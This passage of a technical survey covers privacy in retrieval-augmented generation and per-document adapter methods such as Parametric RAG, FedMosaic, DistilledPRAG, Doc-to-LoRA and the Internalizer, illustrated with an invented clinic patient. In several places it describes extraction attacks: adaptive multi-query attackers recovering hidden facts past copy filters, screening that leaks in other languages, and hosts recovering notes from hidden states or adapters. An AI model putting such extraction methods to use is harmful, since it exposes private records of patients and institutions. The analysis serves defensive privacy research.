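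| Summarising | A model condenses each passage before the main model reads it | Halves untargeted leakage, but more personal details leaked from emails in targeted attacks | Zeng and colleagues |
| Distance threshold | Drops passages too far from the question | Cuts copying, but task ROUGE-L falls from 0.39 to 0.13 | Liu and colleagues, citing Zeng and colleagues |
| Strict anonymisation | Removes names and other identifying details | Search can miss up to 35% more of the relevant documents | Liu and colleagues |
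| Selective anonymisation | Decides which details to remove case by case | Leakage rates of 0.17 on medical chats and 0.33 on emails | Liu and colleagues |
| Screening questions | A model rejects extraction requests | Blocks them in English, but 7.5% leak in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili | Liu and colleagues |
| Backtracking | Rewinds the answer when it starts to match protected text | 24.3% of the context still leaks | Liu and colleagues |

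A distance threshold works against attackers whose queries are unlike anything a real user would ask. It does little against someone who asks about diabetes in order to get diabetes notes, because that query is close to the documents. Summarising fails for a similar reason. The summary keeps whatever is relevant to the question, and a targeted attacker has made the private detail relevant. (Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise, comes in a later section.)

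Access rules address a different problem, because they decide which notes each user may search. Liu and colleagues report a study in which a system checked permissions only after fetching passages, and unauthorised text still reached the context in 86.1% of queries. In other studies, checking permissions inside the database eliminated leaks between customers. The encryption scheme of Zhou and colleagues, mentioned earlier, has a similar effect, because users who fail authentication can search only the public documents.

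These rules depend on correct labels. In their testbed, Liu and colleagues removed the permission labels from 12.5% of the restricted documents and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open. All the affected documents reached the model, and verbatim copying from restricted documents rose from zero to between 9.4% and 12.5%. Access rules also can't stop people with permission from misusing it. The nurse may need to see a diagnosis without being entitled to copy the whole collection.

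### Facts survive when copying stops

The evidence for defences is weaker than the published results suggest. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 108 of the 118 papers report that their defence improved protection, but only 21 mainly measure whether protected content reaches a user or can be reconstructed. The attacker gets a single query in 51 papers, and can send several and adapt each one to the answers in only 11. Many papers use public question-answering data that contains little worth protecting.

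Liu and colleagues therefore tested one defence on several measures at once. Their testbed has 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half from scientific papers. For each document, people wrote three questions about specific facts, and the attacker never sees these questions. The defence checks every answer for runs of eight words that match a protected document and removes those runs. It first normalises the text so that separators or odd formatting can't disguise a match. A simpler filter without this step missed 44 of 46 disguised copies on Qwen3-8B.

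The stronger filter reduced copying of 20 or more consecutive tokens to 0.0%. An attacker with three queries, who could see each answer, refusal and deletion before choosing the next query, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts on Qwen3-8B, compared with 60.0% without the filter. This comparison used only 40 documents and the margins of error overlap, so the filter may have had little effect on how many facts leaked. With the filter, the attacker had recovered only 3.3% of the facts after one query and 5.0% after two, so a one-query test would have made the filter look almost perfect.

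With the filter on, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia articles but 24.4% from scientific papers. Qwen3-8B may have known some of the Wikipedia facts from its training, so the lower figure may be a better guide to leakage from private notes. Human raters also checked a small sample of 18 answers for each model and defence. With the filter on, they found substantial recovery of the source in 38.9% of answers from Phi-4-14B and in none from Qwen3-8B. Leakage varies a good deal between models, but the filter can't be relied on to stop it.

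The filter would delete a sentence copied from Joan Pettifer's note, but "type 2 diabetes", "4 March" and "555-0142" are all much shorter than eight words. If the model puts each of them in a sentence of its own, nothing in the answer matches the note closely enough to remove. A filter could also look for phone numbers, but it would have to let the diagnosis through, because the system exists to give the nurse that answer. Blocking verbatim copying protects the wording, as a publisher would want, but it doesn't keep the facts about a patient private.

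Hiding the text from the host doesn't stop users from extracting private information through the answers either. If the clinic sent an adapter instead of the note, the context would contain no sentences from the note for the model to repeat. But the adapter is useful only if the model can answer questions about the note, so anyone allowed to ask them can collect its facts one at a time. A later section looks at how much wording can also be extracted from an adapted model. The clinic would still need access rules in its own search system, which decides whose adapters to send for each user. It would also have to filter the answers for copied text itself, because this requires comparing them with the original, which the host no longer has.

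## Training one adapter per document

To send the host an adapter instead of Joan Pettifer's note, the clinic first has to make one. In Parametric RAG (Su et al., January 2025), the document's owner trains the adapter.

### From a note to an adapter

The owner prepares each document once, before anyone asks a question. A language model first rewrites the document, keeping the facts and changing the wording. Joan Pettifer's note might become "On 4 March Joan Pettifer reported thirst and blurred vision, and her blood tests showed type 2 diabetes. Ring 555-0142 with the follow-up results." The model then writes questions and answers from the original, such as "What did Joan Pettifer's blood tests confirm?" and "Type 2 diabetes". Su and colleagues used one rewrite and three question-answer pairs per document. The system joins the rewrite d′ to each question q and answer a, which gives three training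 sequences of the form

x = [d′; q; a]

Training adjusts the adapter's matrices A and B to minimise the next-token loss, summed over the sequences x and their tokens t:

− Σx Σt log P(xt | x1, ..., xt−1; θ + Δθ)

θ denotes the frozen weights and Δθ the adapter. The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token. The sum covers every token, including those of the rewritten document and the question, so training fits the adapter to the wording of the rewrite as well as to the answers. Su and colleagues gave each adapter a rank of 2 and made a single pass over the sequences.

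Tang and colleagues point out that an adapter works only with the model it was trained on, or a close variant. The clinic therefore needs its own copy of the host's model, which rules out models whose weights the provider keeps secret. The clinic would also have to retrain every adapter whenever the host switched models.

The clinic also has to be careful about which model generates the rewrites and questions, because that model reads the note. A small model is enough, so the clinic could run this step on its own computers. Su and colleagues found almost no difference in the final scores when they used an 8-billion-parameter model instead of a 1-billion-parameter one.

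### Why the raw text is not enough

A model can memorise a text and still fail to answer questions about it, so training the adapter on the note as it stands, though simpler, may not be enough. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned it on questions about some of them, and then asked about the others. According to a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, accuracy was only 9.7% when the training text contained one version of each biography. It rose above 96.6% with five differently worded versions and the sentences shuffled. Including questions and answers in the original training raised accuracy above 85% even with single versions.

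In Joan Pettifer's note, for example, "type 2 diabetes" comes after "Blood tests confirmed". A model trained on that sentence gets better at producing the diagnosis after those three words, but the nurse's question doesn't contain them. Rewording the note puts the diagnosis after other phrases, and the question-answer pairs train the model to answer a question with the fact.

Su and colleagues saw the same pattern with adapters. When they trained on the document alone, scores fell on every task for both models they tested. Leaving out the question-answer pairs lowered scores more than leaving out the rewrite. But three pairs can't cover every fact in a long document. If none of them mentioned the phone number, the adapter would have to learn it from the text alone, which is less reliable.

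### What the design was for

Su and colleagues presented Parametric RAG in July 2025 at SIGIR, a conference on search technology. They wanted to avoid the extra computation that long contexts require and to integrate the knowledge more deeply by putting it into the model's weights. Passages in the context affect only the keys and values that attention computes for that input. Earlier research suggests, however, that models store most of their facts in the weights of their feed-forward networks, so Su and colleagues put the adapters there.

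The paper doesn't discuss privacy, and its experiments don't test whether an adapter conceals its document. Most of its best results came from a version that also put the passages in the context, which would give the host the text again.

The privacy argument came later, with DistilledPRAG and *FedMosaic*. *FedMosaic* sets a "locality constraint", under which no plaintext document may leave the institution that owns it, and notes that adapters satisfy this automatically. Like DistilledPRAG's promise, this constraint covers only plaintext.

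### Adding adapters together

When the nurse asks her question, the system searches the collection as usual. Su and colleagues used BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and took the top three. The system then adds together the updates from those three passages' adapters before the model answers.

A small example shows how the addition works. Suppose a weight matrix has two rows and two columns, and each adapter has rank 1. Adapter 1 comes from Joan Pettifer's note and adapter 2 from the note of another patient, Martin Oakes, who has asthma. A semicolon marks the start of a new row:

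B1 = [1; 2], A1 = [1 0]

B2 = [0; 1], A2 = [3 1]

Multiplying each pair gives the two updates, and adding them gives the merged update:

B1A1 = [1 0; 2 0]

B2A2 = [0 0; 3 1]

B1A1 + B2A2 = [1 0; 5 1]

The system can get the same result by placing B1 and B2 side by side and stacking A1 on top of A2, then multiplying:

[1 0; 2 1] × [1 0; 3 1] = [1 0; 5 1]

Joining the adapters this way always gives their exact sum, because matrix multiplication pairs each column of the left matrix with the matching row of the right one and adds up the products. The ranks also add up, so three adapters of rank 2 make one of rank 6. However, the host can see where one patient's adapter ends and the next begins. If the clinic sent the sum instead, the host couldn't read those boundaries directly, but each sum would be as large as the weight matrix it modifies.

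Adding the A and B matrices separately gives a different answer:

(B1 + B2)(A1 + A2) = [1; 3] × [4 1] = [4 1; 12 3]

The excess over the correct sum is [3 1; 7 2], which equals B1A2 + B2A1. These cross terms are not part of either document's update. Roughly, A determines which inputs an adapter responds to and B determines what it adds to the output, so B1A2 responds to inputs that match Martin Oakes's note by adding output learned from Joan Pettifer's. N documents produce N(N − 1) cross terms, so 16 documents produce 240 of them alongside the 16 documents' own updates.

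Averaging the matrices separately also scales the updates incorrectly. Dividing both sums by N divides their product by N², so with two documents, each document's own update has a quarter of its original strength instead of half.

Papers disagree on how much the cross terms matter. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, found that merging A and B separately usually lowered performance by more than 10% on average. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, found a much smaller effect with adapters trained on Wikipedia articles. With the scaling corrected, the version with cross terms did about as well as one that averaged the products of A and B, whether or not the model could see the article. They had initially made the N² error, and scores fell smoothly from 82% to 62% of what each article's own adapter achieved as they merged more articles, from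 4 to 32. They attributed this drop to merging itself until they found the mistake.

### Why adapters interfere

Merging adapters can fail badly even when the arithmetic is right. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter per document for Qwen3-8B, using documents the model mostly didn't know. They then averaged the adapters of the retrieved documents.

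| Questions about | No document | One passage retrieved | More passages retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM technical support | 21.1 | 57.4 | 23.5 (three passages) |
| Company earnings reports | 2.9 | 34.5 | 4.9 (three passages) |
| Long stories and articles | 43.6 | 70.8 | 44.2 (ten passages) |

Scores are out of 100. With the larger number of passages, the merged adapters did barely better than giving the model no document. The merging methods the researchers compared scored within about a point of each other.

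Pulici and colleagues measured the loss more directly by training 150 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one per article, and asking the model to fill in blanks in sentences about an article it couldn't see. An article's own adapter raised recall by about 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. When they merged 16 or more adapters, only 12% to 16% of this gain remained, and the margin of error included zero. A single adapter trained on the same articles together kept 94%. An adapter of that size can therefore hold the facts in 16 to 32 articles, and the loss comes from merging.

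But if the clinic trained one adapter on all its notes, it would have to retrain the adapter whenever a note changed, and every question would give the host an adapter trained on the whole collection instead of on a few retrieved notes.

Sharing an adapter between documents can also cause interference. When FedMosaic assigned documents to adapters at random, the F1 score fell sharply as the number of documents per adapter rose from 1 to 20, and longer training didn't fix it. FedMosaic used Su and colleagues' adapter settings, whereas Pulici and colleagues used rank 8 and also adapted the attention weights. This difference in adapter size may explain the conflicting results.

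Part of the problem with merging is that averaging ten adapters leaves each with a tenth of its strength. Summing them avoids this, but it adds up whatever the adapters have in common. Every training sequence ends with a question and an answer, so each adapter learns a style of answering along with the facts. Su and colleagues' results suggest that this style matters, since scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons when they trained the adapters on 600 general question-answer pairs before any documents.

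Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, argue that this shared behaviour accumulates. If three adapters each push the model towards short answers, their sum pushes three times as hard. The researchers trained one adapter for the general task and then trained each document's adapter on top of it, with a constraint that discourages or prevents overlap between the two. In its strict form, the constraint is

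AK AT⊤ = 0

where AT belongs to the task adapter, AK to the document's adapter, and ⊤ means swapping rows and columns. The document's adapter then responds only to input directions that the task adapter ignores. The system adds the task adapter once, however many documents it retrieves. With between one and ten documents, scores generally held steadier than in Parametric RAG, although the benefit varied between datasets and models.

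Overlap between adapters may not fully explain why merging them loses facts. Su, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary document adapters had very similar parameters even when the passages were unrelated. Pulici and colleagues used a different training recipe, and their updates pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0066 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Merging still lost most of the facts.

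### FedMosaic: clusters, masks and selection

Suppose the clinic and two hospitals use FedMosaic to answer questions using all their records. One server runs the language model. Each institution has its own copy of the base model and the same reranker as the others.

Before any questions arrive, each institution uses embeddings to group documents with similar meanings. It caps each cluster at between 5 and 10 documents because larger clusters bring back the interference. It then trains one adapter per cluster with the Parametric RAG procedure, so Joan Pettifer's note would probably share an adapter with other diabetes patients' notes.

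To keep the documents in a cluster apart, the institution freezes the adapter and trains a mask M for each document. A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one for each row of B, and a zero switches that row off. The masked update is

(M ∘ B)A

where ∘ means multiplying each row of B by its entry in the mask. In the earlier example, the mask [0; 1] would turn Joan Pettifer's update from [1 0; 2 0] into [0 0; 2 0]. The training minimises the next-token loss on the document plus a penalty for rows left on, so each document tends to use only part of the adapter.

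When a question arrives, the server sends it to every institution. Each one searches its own collection, scores its best five documents with the reranker, and uploads the scores and masks but not yet the adapters. The server then chooses documents one at a time. At each step it picks the document i with the highest value of

si − 0.8 × (average overlap between mask i and the masks already chosen)

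The relevance score is sᵢ, and the overlap of two masks is the share of rows that both leave on. Suppose Joan Pettifer's note scores 0.9 and the server chooses it first. A second note scores 0.8, but its mask overlaps hers on three quarters of the rows, so its value drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2. The server instead chooses a third note, which scores 0.7 and has no overlap with hers. The rule can therefore pass over a more relevant document to avoid overlap.

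The server requests adapters from the institutions only for the documents it has chosen. It applies the masks and adds up the updates, weighting each in proportion to its relevance score. In FedMosaic's tests, selecting adapters this way generally worked better than merging all of them, by up to 21% on one type of question.

### Latent routing

Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters*, reduce the number of adapters further with Poly-PRAG, which keeps about 20 for the whole collection and represents each document as a mixture of them. Each document has its own routing weights, one row per adapted layer, which set how much of each shared adapter to use. Poly-PRAG trains the adapters and routing weights together, with the same rewrites, question-answer pairs and next-token loss as Parametric RAG.

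Poly-PRAG mixes the A and B matrices separately, which creates cross terms. These are less of a problem here because the mixing already happens during training, so the loss accounts for its effects. When Su, Mo and colleagues replaced the routing weights with equal weights for all adapters on every document, the average F1 score on Llama-3-8B fell from 42.7 to 35.5 out of 100.

To add a document later, the owner can keep the existing adapters and train only the new document's routing weights. Su, Mo and colleagues tested this on a set of comparison questions, where it scored 41.4, against 42.5 for the full method. This is weak evidence that the approach works, because only 3% of the documents were new and the same base model had scored 39.5 on those questions with no documents. A new mixture of adapters trained on other patients' notes seems unlikely to teach the model a phone number that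 none of those notes contained. The experiments also used only 300 documents per dataset, and a larger collection might need more adapters.

### What leaves the owner

Parametric RAG and Poly-PRAG don't treat the owner and the host as separate parties. The table assumes that the clinic does the search and the training on its own machines and the host only runs the model.

| Design | What the host holds before any question | What the host receives for a question | Who reads the question |
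|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter per document | Base model only | Adapters of the retrieved notes | Clinic and host |
| FedMosaic | Base model only | Scores and masks from every institution, then adapters for the chosen documents' clusters | Server and every institution |
| Latent routing | Base model and shared adapters trained on the whole collection | Routing weights of the retrieved notes | Clinic and host |

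With one adapter per document, a note never reaches the host in any form unless a search retrieves it. Latent routing loses this advantage because its shared adapters, trained on every note, stay loaded on the host, much as the index operator in standard RAG holds the whole collection from the start. Several institutions would also find it hard to build such adapters together, because joint training would normally require pooling their documents.

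Despite its locality constraint, FedMosaic sends the server more than the parameters selected for one document. If the server chooses Joan Pettifer's note, the clinic uploads the adapter for the whole cluster, which it trained on her note and those of up to nine other patients. The server applies her mask after the upload, so it also receives the rows that the mask switches off. The clinic could reduce this exposure by applying the mask first and sending only the remaining rows.

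The relevance scores also reveal information, even when the server rejects the document. If the clinic's best match for a question about Joan Pettifer scores far higher than either hospital's, the server can guess who treated her without seeing an adapter. The attacker in the previous section needed a series of careful questions to learn something similar. The server also sends the question to everyone, so both hospitals learn that somebody is asking about Joan Pettifer's diagnosis, even if neither has treated her.

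## Generating an adapter in one pass

Joan Pettifer's doctor might correct her diagnosis at ten o'clock, and the nurse might ask about it at five past. With Parametric RAG, the clinic has to repeat the whole training procedure for the new note before the model can use it to answer. *Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (Tan, He et al., 2025) estimates that this takes as much computation as processing 12 tokens for every token in the document. Chen and colleagues, who built DistilledPRAG, found that new documents delayed an answer by about 18 seconds with a 1-billion-parameter model and 100 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter one.

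The delay grows with the number of documents. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on single passages, using a related method and a 2-billion-parameter model. Each passage took about two minutes with 20 practice questions and more than ten minutes with 100. At two minutes each, 200,000 notes would take the same machine about nine months.

An adapter generator is a network that engineers train in advance on many documents. It then turns any new document into an adapter in a single forward pass, so the clinic could replace Joan Pettifer's adapter within about a second of the doctor saving the note.

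### DyPRAG: imitating trained adapters

Tan and colleagues treat Parametric RAG's training procedure as a function that takes a document and returns an adapter. They ran the procedure on 4,800 documents and then trained a small network to imitate it. Their system, DyPRAG, generates an adapter in three steps:

1. The base model reads the document, and the system keeps only the last layer's hidden state for the final token. This vector, s, stands for the whole document.
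2. For each matrix of the adapter, the network squeezes s and the layer number l down to p numbers, then expands those into the matrix's entries: B = reshape(U · ReLU(D · [s; l])). D and U are learned matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Another D and U produce A.
3. The system averages the adapters of the retrieved documents and adds the result to the base model.

The training loss has three parts:

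L = Lpred + 100 Lmse + 0.01 Lkl

Lpred is the next-token loss from Parametric RAG. Lmse is the squared difference between the generated adapter and the trained one, and Lkl measures how much the two adapters' predictions differ.

Poly-PRAG (Su, Mo and colleagues) objects that DyPRAG still needs a trained adapter for each document. It does for its 4,800 training documents, but not for new ones, where the delay from training matters. DyPRAG's generator also receives only one vector per document, and Poly-PRAG's more serious objection is that this partial information limits the quality of the adapters.

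Tan and colleagues' results support this. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, reducing p from 32 to 2 did not lower the score on a set of complex web questions (31.9 at p = 32, 32.7 at p = 2). With p at 2, only 336 numbers in the adapter can vary between documents, because the model has 28 layers with three adapted matrices each, and each matrix needs an A and a B. An adapter with so few free numbers probably holds a general style of answering and not much detail. Recalling a phone number is more like answering PopQA, a test of facts about obscure subjects, than like adopting a style. On PopQA, DyPRAG scored 6.6 with this model, compared with 21.6 for separately trained adapters and 2.9 for the model with no documents.

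### DistilledPRAG: imitating standard RAG

Chen and colleagues published DistilledPRAG in the Findings of ACL in July 2026. They argue that Parametric RAG and DyPRAG have two flaws. Both make a separate adapter for each document, so no adapter captures connections between documents. Both also run the model on the question alone, which produces a different pattern of hidden states than standard RAG does. DistilledPRAG therefore makes a single adapter from all the retrieved documents and keeps the shape of a standard RAG input.

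#### The generator

Suppose the search returns Joan Pettifer's note and two others. The generator joins the three notes into one text and processes it as follows:

1. LongT5, a language model designed for long documents, turns the text into one vector per token. Its weights stay frozen.
2. The generator has one learned query vector for each layer of the host's model, so 32 for Llama-3-8B. Each query uses cross-attention to gather information from the document's token vectors. (Cross-attention works like ordinary attention, except that one sequence looks at another instead of at itself.)
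3. The 32 resulting vectors then attend to one another, which lets the updates for different layers fit together.
4. A feed-forward network expands each vector into that layer's part of a rank-2 adapter.

The host receives this adapter, the question, and a row of placeholders that stands in for the notes. Chen and colleagues draw the placeholder's embedding at random from a distribution with the same mean and variance as the model's vocabulary embeddings, then freeze it. The embedding therefore resembles that of an ordinary word but carries no information about any document.

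#### The training

The training data comes from 30,000 Wikipedia documents. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, wrote 139,723 question-answer pairs about single documents and 149,356 about random pairs of documents. For each question, the teacher is the ordinary model reading the real documents, as in standard RAG. The student is the same model with the adapter, reading placeholders. Training changes only the generator, to minimise

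L = Lgen + 0.5 Lcos + 0.1 LKL

Lgen is the answer loss, which falls as the student gives the reference answer a higher probability. LKL is the divergence between the teacher's and the student's output probabilities at each token of the answer, so the student also learns which other answers the teacher gives a high probability.

Lcos compares hidden states. For layer j it takes 1 minus the cosine similarity between the teacher's states and the student's, then averages over all M layers with weights proportional to j:

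Lcos = Σj j (1 − cos(hj teacher, hj student)) / Σj j

With 32 layers, the weights add up to 528, so the last layer counts for about 6% of the total and the first for 0.2%. Chen and colleagues chose this weighting because they believe the layers nearest the output matter most.

The hidden-state loss may weaken privacy. It trains the student to match the hidden states of a model that was given the notes, and the attacks described earlier recover text from hidden states. If the student matches the teacher closely at the placeholder positions, the host could try those attacks on its own machine. An exact token-by-token search would probably fail because the student's states are only approximations, but a model trained to translate hidden states into text might still work. Chen and colleagues' reconstruction tests start from the adapter's weights, so they don't show whether attacks on the student's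 hidden states would succeed.

#### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and averaged F1 over eight groups of questions.

| Base model | Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Complete system | 36.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | No hidden-state loss | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | No output-divergence loss | 31.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Answer loss only | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Complete system | 28.3 |
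| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B writes the training questions | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Single-document questions only | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Placeholder embedding drawn without matching the vocabulary | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Placeholder embedding changes during training | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No placeholders | 23.3 |

Trained with only the answer loss, DistilledPRAG scored about the same as DyPRAG in these tests (29.6). Most of its advantage over DyPRAG therefore seems to come from imitating standard RAG, not from the larger generator. The hidden-state loss, which carries the privacy risk, adds only 1.4 points, so a cautious owner could reasonably train without it.

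The questions about pairs of documents mattered more than their modest effect in the table suggests. On 100 hard questions that required combining documents, DistilledPRAG scored 30.9, Parametric RAG 11.8 and DyPRAG 5.0. DeepSeek-V3 wrote these questions too, which may favour the system trained on its style, but merging separate adapters clearly worked badly on them.

With one adapter for several documents, scores fell as the number of passages returned by the search rose from one to five, because irrelevant passages go into the weights along with relevant ones. The clinic also can't prepare the adapter in advance, since it depends on which notes the search returns together. On the other hand, the host receives one block of weights with no visible boundary between patients.

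#### The length of the notes

The placeholders reveal only the combined length of the notes, which usually discloses little. Length could matter if it is distinctive, for instance if the clinic's negative test results all follow a 60-token template and its positive ones run to several hundred. Removing the placeholders would hide the length, but it lowered the average F1 from 28.3 to 23.3. The clinic could instead pad every input to a fixed length. Chen and colleagues trained the generator with matching lengths, so padding might reduce accuracy unless the training included it.

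### Doc-to-LoRA: no placeholders and no reference answers

Doc-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI released in February 2026, also trains a student to imitate a teacher that reads the document. They call this context distillation. For a document c, a question x and a response y, the generator H learns to minimise

KL( P(y | x, c; θ) ‖ P(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The student receives only the question, and its target is the answer the model would give with the document in its context, even if that answer is wrong.

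The training set had about 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages. A 12-billion-parameter model wrote ten questions for each page, and the target model answered them. A comparison halfway through training used SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Training on these answers reached 82% of the score of a model that could read the passage, while training on the next-token loss reached 76%.

To make an adapter, the target model first reads the document. At each layer, eight learned queries attend to the hidden states of the document's tokens. Each query produces one row of A and one column of B, so the adapter has rank 8. The generator has 309 million trainable parameters. It splits a long document into chunks and places their adapters side by side, so their ranks add, as when a host sums adapters. Charakorn and colleagues built versions for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

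Generated adapters can hold exact details. Charakorn and colleagues tested this by hiding a four-digit number in filler text. They trained a simplified generator on texts of at most 256 tokens, and the model could recall the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. The test was easier than it sounds because training and testing used the same question, so the generator could learn to ignore everything except the number. An adapter made from Joan Pettifer's note would have to hold the rest of the note as well as her phone number.

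An adapter can also interfere with what the model already knows. Charakorn and colleagues generated adapters from irrelevant text and then tested the model on SQuAD questions. Its score fell from 0.201 to 0.096 when the text was a one-line instruction, and from 0.175 to 0.126 when it was a book chapter. They suspect the generator learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every training question was. If the clinic's search returned the wrong note, the adapter might therefore make the answer worse than it would be with no note.

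### CLIK: generating the whole adapter together

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Doc-to-LoRA's weakness is generating each layer's update separately. The paper's generator, CLIK, released in October 2026, divides the adapter into a grid of small blocks of weights. The blocks attend to one another within and across layers, and use cross-attention to read the document. The frozen target model, Qwen3-4B, encodes the document, and CLIK combines the hidden states from all of that model's layers using learned weights. The generator has 1.01 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as the model it adapts, and is again trained by context distillation.

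When Zhong and colleagues removed both kinds of attention between blocks and kept the generator the same size, the average F1 over six datasets fell from 30.0 to 11.4. They also retrained Doc-to-LoRA on their own data, and it averaged 13.6, which may understate how well the method works. On SQuAD, the retrained version reached about 41% of the ROUGE-L score of a model reading the passage, whereas Charakorn and colleagues reported 82.5% for theirs, on a different base model. The retrained version's answers also contained nearly as many of the correct words as CLIK's (79% against 82%) but included more surrounding text, which F1 penalises.

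Another test gives better evidence that CLIK stores more of the document. It used pairs of passages that differed in one invented fact, and the adapters generated from each pair had to answer the same question. This resembles asking about Joan Pettifer before and after her doctor changes the diagnosis. CLIK's adapters gave the value in their own passage 72.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for Doc-to-LoRA. *SHINE* (2026), a generator trained first to reproduce texts and then to answer questions about them, reached 53.2%. A model that had the passage itself in its prompt reached 93.8%. When a passage contradicted a well-known fact, CLIK followed the passage in 56.1% of cases and gave the well-known fact in 32.4%.

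Zhong and colleagues found much less interference than Charakorn and colleagues did. On general-knowledge questions unrelated to the passage, all three generators kept more than 95% of the base model's accuracy. The tests used different questions and training data, so interference may depend heavily on how engineers train the generator.

In the adapters CLIK generates, two of the three adapted matrices in each layer changed little from one passage to another. Most of the variation was in the B matrix of the third, the one that produces the feed-forward network's output. A version that generates only those B matrices and shares everything else across documents produces 1.5 million numbers per document instead of 21.2 million, and its average F1 was 26.4. An owner who used it would send the host fewer numbers, but a host trying to read the note would know which ones to study.

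Zhong and colleagues also tried updating an existing adapter with new text instead of generating another. The F1 score on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2, so when the clinic corrects a note, it should regenerate the adapter from the whole note.

### The Internalizer: a much larger target

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, but *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), which also appeared in October, generated adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters.

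Training against such a large model takes a lot of compute, so Devine and colleagues did most of it on five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. About 90% of the generator is a shared core that doesn't depend on the target, with thin layers at either end to fit each model. They then connected the core to the large model and continued training for about three days on 64 high-end GPUs. In a small trial with 64-token documents, a generator with the pretrained core passed 90% accuracy, while one trained from scratch on the large model was still below 75% after the same number of steps.

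The Internalizer learns to make the model reproduce the document word for word, given only the adapter and the instruction "Reproduce the document." Training uses the next-token loss, with up to 2.5 times the weight on tokens the model still gets wrong, since these are often names and numbers. This objective is worrying for the document's owner, because a host that received such an adapter for Joan Pettifer's note would only need to type the same instruction to recover the text.

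On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model with an adapter predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly, against 63.4% without one. These figures use teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct earlier tokens at every step, so a document it wrote out on its own would contain more mistakes. At 8,192 tokens, beyond the lengths used in training, the adapter barely helped. At 16,384, accuracy fell to between 22% and 25%, far worse than with no adapter. Devine and colleagues have not yet tested whether the system can answer questions.

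The Internalizer needs no placeholders, but its adapters still reveal roughly how long a document is. Each chunk of up to 512 tokens adds 16 to the rank, so anyone holding the adapter can count the chunks. Devine and colleagues also expect the adapter to be most useful when the document stays in the context alongside it, which would give the host the text again.

### Merging before the weights exist

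All these generators except DistilledPRAG have to combine several adapters when an answer needs several documents. Combining generated adapters poses a different problem from combining trained ones. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on the same passages. Separately trained adapters pointed in almost unrelated directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.03 or less, while the average for generated adapters was 0.14 with Doc-to-LoRA and 0.89 with *SHINE*. Adding ten *SHINE* adapters therefore makes their common part nearly ten times as strong, while the parts specific to each document stay small.

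Latent Merger combines the documents one step earlier. Each generator computes intermediate vectors, called latents, before it produces the adapter weights. Latent Merger averages the documents' latents, adds a correction from a small trained network, and passes the result through the generator's frozen final stage to produce one adapter of normal size. It is trained so that the merged adapter gives the same answers as each document's own adapter.

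The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on SQuAD questions, each about one of the merged passages. With only the adapter for that passage, the model scored 66.8 using Doc-to-LoRA and 56.8 using SHINE.

| Method | Doc-to-LoRA, 2 passages | 5 | 10 | *SHINE*, 2 passages | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the adapters | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average A and B separately | 41.2 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 44.7 | 29.5 | 23.7 |
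| Average the latents | 47.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 45.4 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

Simply adding the adapters together fails completely at ten passages, even though Doc-to-LoRA's training includes joining adapters from chunks of one document. Latent Merger does best throughout, but with five passages it still loses more than half of Doc-to-LoRA's score. A clinic that used it would do better to retrieve one or two notes than ten.

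Results on questions that need two documents were similar to DistilledPRAG's. The merger trained on SQuAD answered 36% of these questions correctly, no better than plain averaging. A merger whose training included examples from a teacher that read both documents together answered 42% correctly.

### Where the generator runs

The clinic has to run the generator itself because the generator takes the notes as input. How practical this is depends on which network processes them.

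| System | What reads the document | Largest target model in these tests | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyPRAG | The target model | Llama-3-8B | Matching a trained adapter |
| DistilledPRAG | LongT5 | Qwen3-14B | Correct answers and imitation of standard RAG |
| Doc-to-LoRA | The target model | Mistral-7B | Answering as if the document were present |
| *SHINE* | The target model, with additions | Qwen3-8B | Reproducing the text, then answering questions |
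| CLIK | The target model | Qwen3-4B | Answering as if the document were present |
| Internalizer | The target model | DeepSeek v4 Flash, 284B | Reproducing the text |

In five of the six systems, the target model also reads the document, so, as with per-document training, the clinic would need hardware capable of answering the questions locally. For the Internalizer, it would have to run a 284-billion-parameter model on site. The papers don't raise this objection to using a remote host, which follows from their designs. They mostly aim to save computation and assume that one party does everything.

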